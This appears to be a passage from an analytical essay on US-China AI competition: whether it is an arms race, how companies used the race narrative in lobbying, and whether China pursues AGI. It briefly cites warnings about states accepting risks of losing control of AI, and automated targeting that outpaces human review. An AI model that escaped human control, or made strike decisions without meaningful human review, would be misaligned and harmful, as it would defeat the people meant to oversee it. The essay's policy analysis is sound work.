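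"Security dilemma" fits AI competition more easily than "arms race" partly because it has fewer requirements. Almost any two suspicious states with modern armies are in some kind of security dilemma, so applying the term to AI competition does not tell us how severe the dilemma is. Scharre adds a specific way in which AI could make it severe.

### A contest in speed

Machines can decide faster than people, though not always better. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made bad decisions but made them faster. An army that waits for human approval might lose to one that does not, so each side has a reason to automate even if both would prefer to keep people in charge.

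Warships already have automatic defenses against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to respond. Scharre fears that machine control will spread from these defenses across the battlefield, a prospect that some Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity". Political leaders might then be unable to stop an escalation, because their forces would be acting faster than the leaders could give orders.

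He draws a comparison with financial markets, where trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to flash crashes, or sudden plunges in prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too quickly. But no regulator has authority over two armies at war, so the states themselves would have to agree on any limits.

Scharre is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", in the sense biologists use for predators and prey that keep evolving in response to each other. Faster cheetahs catch no more gazelles if the gazelles have become faster too. So even the best-known critic of the phrase objects only to using it to describe the budgets.

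In the 2025 interview, Scharre expected the shift to take decades, but parts of it are arriving sooner. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, running on Anthropic's Claude and Palantir software, helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In testing, a 20-person cell using Maven matched the efficiency of the 2,000-person cell of the 2003 Iraq war. Späth argues that this speed already makes meaningful human review implausible at scale.

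That may be too strong. If 20 people shared 1,000 targets over 24 hours, each could spend almost half an hour on a target, but only by working without a break. The Iranian case is also weak evidence of a contest, because Späth does not describe Iran automating in response. Ukraine is a better example, because jamming cuts the link between pilots and their drones, and Ukrainian engineers have responded by building drones that can lock on to a target and finish the attack alone. Ukraine insists that a person still confirms each strike, but Späth expects that step to disappear because it takes time.

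### Whether it is even a race

Some critics reject the word "race" as well as the word "arms". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI competition lacks the finish line of a race, such as planting a flag on the Moon in the space race. The only way to win a military AI race for good, they argue, would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission, and politicians who talk about winning rarely say they mean this.

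They also argue that a leader's advances help its rivals catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on a rival's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

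Arbel and Tokson concede that some knowledge spreads slowly. They note that a few producers have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. This concession matters for AI because AI companies need advanced chips. A country could therefore keep a lead in computing power for years, even if it lost its lead in ideas within months.

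Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. She grants that this is hard to get across when the people involved say they are racing and behave accordingly. But her objection is about what they stand to gain by arriving first, and how fast they are going does not answer it.

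Stefka Schmid, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter propose "geopolitical innovation race" as a better name than "arms race". For a 2025 study, they analyzed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, examining the expected payoffs, the networks of actors, the motives and the meanings given to AI. Their German summary, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, reports that governments waver between treating AI as a contest with one winner and treating it as something from which everyone can gain. Governments pursue wealth and status as well as security, and they usually describe AI as a key technology for the economy. They mention weapons only occasionally, as when a Chinese document refers to "killer bees".

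This is good evidence that "arms race" leaves out much of what governments say they want. But governments write such papers partly to impress investors and allies. The ones cited in the summary also date from 2017 to 2021, well before Hegseth's orders, and Schmid and colleagues themselves note that the American state and industry have grown closer since 2025.

### What the spending test may miss

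That closeness points to a weakness in Scharre's test. Wallace looked for arms races in military budgets, but AI companies now pay to develop systems that armies later use. The Pentagon used Claude to plan strikes on Iran, for instance, but the defense budget does not include the cost of the computing that trained Claude. A country could therefore become much stronger militarily while its defense spending grew at a normal rate.

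Scharre answers that most private AI investment does not go into weapons. That argument was stronger when armies took many years to adopt commercial technology. But if all private investment counted, every industrial boom in a country with rivals would be an arms race. Wallace's requirement about causes is more useful here than his thresholds. Companies that invest to win customers are not in an arms race, even if armed forces later buy their products. Their investment would be much closer to an arms race if a government subsidized or directed it in response to a rival's actions.

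Some analysts also argue that the winner takes all. Späth says that most countries can get good enough AI without building the best models, but that for the United States and China AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post". He considers superiority in models, computing power and talent decisive in their struggle for global hegemony. Yet he finds that open-source models, which anyone can download, consistently catch up with the best ones within months, and he calls this the great equalizer "for now".

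How much a short lead matters depends on how fast AI improves compared with how fast rivals copy it. Suppose a rival is always four months behind. If capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader is only about 1.3 times as capable as its rival. If AI began to improve itself and capability doubled every month, the leader would be sixteen times as capable. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would bring such growth, because returns in technology usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. If they are wrong, a short lead could be decisive even if knowledge leaks as quickly as it does now.

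## How the race argument is used, and whether China is racing to AGI

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2025 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the Chinese state is not in the race to AGI. He did not deny that the US and China compete over AI, but he thought American actors had almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance. He described the real race as one between "predominantly US-headquartered companies", in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length.

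The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) agrees that the companies are racing, but sees a second barely controlled race between the United States and China. Whether that second race exists should depend on Chinese policy. Many people in Washington were sure that China was racing before they had looked at its policy, and some of the companies had helped persuade them.

### Who used the argument, and for what

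Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in April 2026 with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. "When the Chips are Down" traces how technology companies used the story of a race with China from 2017 to 2025. Liu's companion article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, uses advertisements, white papers, testimony and submissions to government to compare what people said about China with what they wanted at the time.

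The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes companies and security officials using the race argument to resist privacy and antitrust rules and to win state support. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. *Against racing to AGI* recounts that a congressional commission recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about a privacy scandal in 2018, his notes included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

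In 2024 opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, used the race argument against it. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his stated objection was that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

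OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. The company cited competition with China as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data. It also warned that state regulation could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Looser copyright rules might well help OpenAI compete with Chinese developers, but OpenAI would benefit from them even if China had no AI industry.

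The same year, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law. Lawfare reported that advertisements for the ban used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand." Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz then launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." In May 2026 *Wired* reported that a nonprofit with links to the fund was stoking fears about China. People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with its own interest in presenting American fears as manufactured, repeated the story for foreign readers in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026).

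People have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Biden's officials wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that it could not reach AGI first. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology, and he preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to China making its own chips. Nvidia, which sells the American chips, agreed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the loosening of export controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently raced either.

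The argument is also hard to refute. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder, 2026) describes how officials and the public in the United States and China discussed DeepSeek's R1 model. American export controls had led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China, the H800, and DeepSeek did well with it. Each government found support for what it already believed, as American officials concluded that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua concluded that they had failed.

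### When politicians used it against the companies

In 2026 the race argument worked against some of the executives who had made it. The White House postponed an executive order on AI oversight in May. The order Trump then signed asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents the order as a sharp change of course. But it is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot approve or block a launch. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order for an industry self-regulatory body has stalled.

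By September, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump refused because he saw leadership in AI as a key part of the competition with China. Weeks later he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

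These events complicate the view that companies invent the race and politicians repeat it. Altman had said that the United States "has got to lead" in AI, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Three years later the president was using much the same argument against them. The race framing also left room for some oversight and diplomacy. The June order was a weak step toward oversight, and in November Liu and Widder reported that Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen.

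The record of lobbying can show who used the race argument, when, and what they wanted, but not that safety rules would have been stronger without it. Companies would have complained about the cost of rules they disliked even if China had never published an AI plan. A survey experiment can test part of the effect by showing race rhetoric to a random subset of participants, then asking all of them about safety rules. But this measures public opinion, while much lobbying is aimed at a few hundred legislators.

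A claim can also be true even if the people making it profit from it. The critics have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded think tanks that appear to have shaped Biden's policy, and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

### The bargain behind deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines what a country would gain by giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes it as "win first, tidy up later." The sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

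Abiri thinks America's lead will not last. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing power as China. The figures are good evidence about chatbots that anyone can try, but weaker evidence about the gap between the companies' unreleased systems.

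He also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation, as he acknowledges, and a carmaker probably loses less from a three-month delay than an AI company does. His point about security is stronger. If rivals soon copy whatever a country builds, a country that rushes out a dangerous capability will soon face rivals that have it too.

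Internationally, according to Abiri, each power avoids binding limits in case they hold it back more than its rival. The only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety, is to meet again. Governments weaken agreements on many subjects, so this alone does not prove that the race framing was responsible. More direct evidence comes from a 2025 conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

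Abiri finds a similar, though narrower, bargain in China. In the final 2023 rules for generative AI, Chinese officials dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing before release, which would have slowed companies down. They kept the security assessments and the demand that AI uphold "core socialist values", both of which protect the Party.

### What China says it wants

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the country's industries, and its most urgent priorities are economic growth and demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Wire China reports that most influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that there is no sign of a Manhattan Project for it. The state also has not made a concerted move to centralize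 computing power, which a serious national effort to build AGI would require.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a report that Beijing told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies.

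The companies' ambitions look real, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The line in the Five-Year Plan commits the government to very little, and perhaps to even less than the English suggests, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Xi's speeches and the bank's money are good evidence of a technology race. They also suggest that Ó hÉigeartaigh's description of the race narrative as almost entirely American holds only for the race to superintelligence, since Chinese leaders plainly talk about AI as a contest.

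Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks prejudice affects how Americans interpret China's aims. In "Yellow Techno-Peril" (2024), McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race revives the old racist image of Asia as a threat to Western civilization.

### The will or the chips

China may talk about practical uses of AI because it lacks the chips for more ambitious work. Its laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money than American ones. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, argues in Transformer that betting everything on computing power and AGI would therefore make no sense for them.

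*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell by 70 percent a year between 2020 and 2022. As a rough calculation, if computing needs fall at that rate, a Chinese developer with a tenth of its American rival's computing power (roughly the ratio Abiri gives for the two countries) could train a given model about 1.9 years after its rival could. Chinese models have followed American ones much more closely than that. One reason is the copying that Arbel and Tokson describe, which helps a follower but not a developer trying to reach AGI first. The shortage of chips is therefore a bigger obstacle to winning a race to AGI than to staying close behind.

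The Chinese state has not centralized computing, and the shortage makes this stronger evidence that it is not racing to AGI, because a government that badly wanted AGI and had few chips would have every reason to pool them. China's priorities also seem to predate the shortage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the AI+ Initiative is very much in line with how the Party imagined AI six years earlier, before the United States imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022. But few governments were planning for AGI at that time.

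Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choice of other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy. On the public evidence, the Chinese state currently lacks both the will and the chips to race to AGI. A secret program could change that judgment, and Abiri notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque.

### The case for staying ahead

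People who want the United States to race can accept all of this. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually take AGI seriously. A government can change its policy in a week, but data centers and power plants take years to build, so a country that waited for proof of a Chinese program might find out too late. Aschenbrenner thought the survival of the free world was at stake, because superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent.

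Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. This would give them what he called "robust military superiority", a phrase quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. The democracies would also offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries. Authoritarian governments could then liberalize and join, or face a coalition with better weapons.

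Aschenbrenner also argued for racing on safety grounds. He wrote that a "healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument, since a leader in that model takes more care the further ahead it is. If the critics are right that China is not racing, a comfortable lead should be easier to get.

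Some supporters also see benefits for peace. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that speeding up AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also take the rivalry seriously, but they oppose a sprint. Their "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) proposes that states deter any bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage it. They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, and compare the result to "global Russian roulette". That January, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War."

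*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a lot has to go right for Aschenbrenner's plan to work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The United States would then have to frighten China into accepting American safety rules, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Even if all this worked, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

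According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a monopoly is doubtful because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow, and the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself either. The essay allows for an exception if the advantage were immediately decisive, as people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly believe it would be. A race might also cause the awakening that Aschenbrenner predicted. The 2026 Cambridge essay collection warns about this kind of self-fulfilling belief.

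The argument that a lead allows time for safety also depends on somebody being willing to slow down. Trump has said that "we are leading China, and all others", yet he refused a slowdown that leaders of the main American AI companies supported. Aschenbrenner could answer that the time to slow down will come later, once AI begins to improve itself. But by then winning would seem more valuable and China more threatening, and the decision would fall to officials who had spent years saying that America must win.
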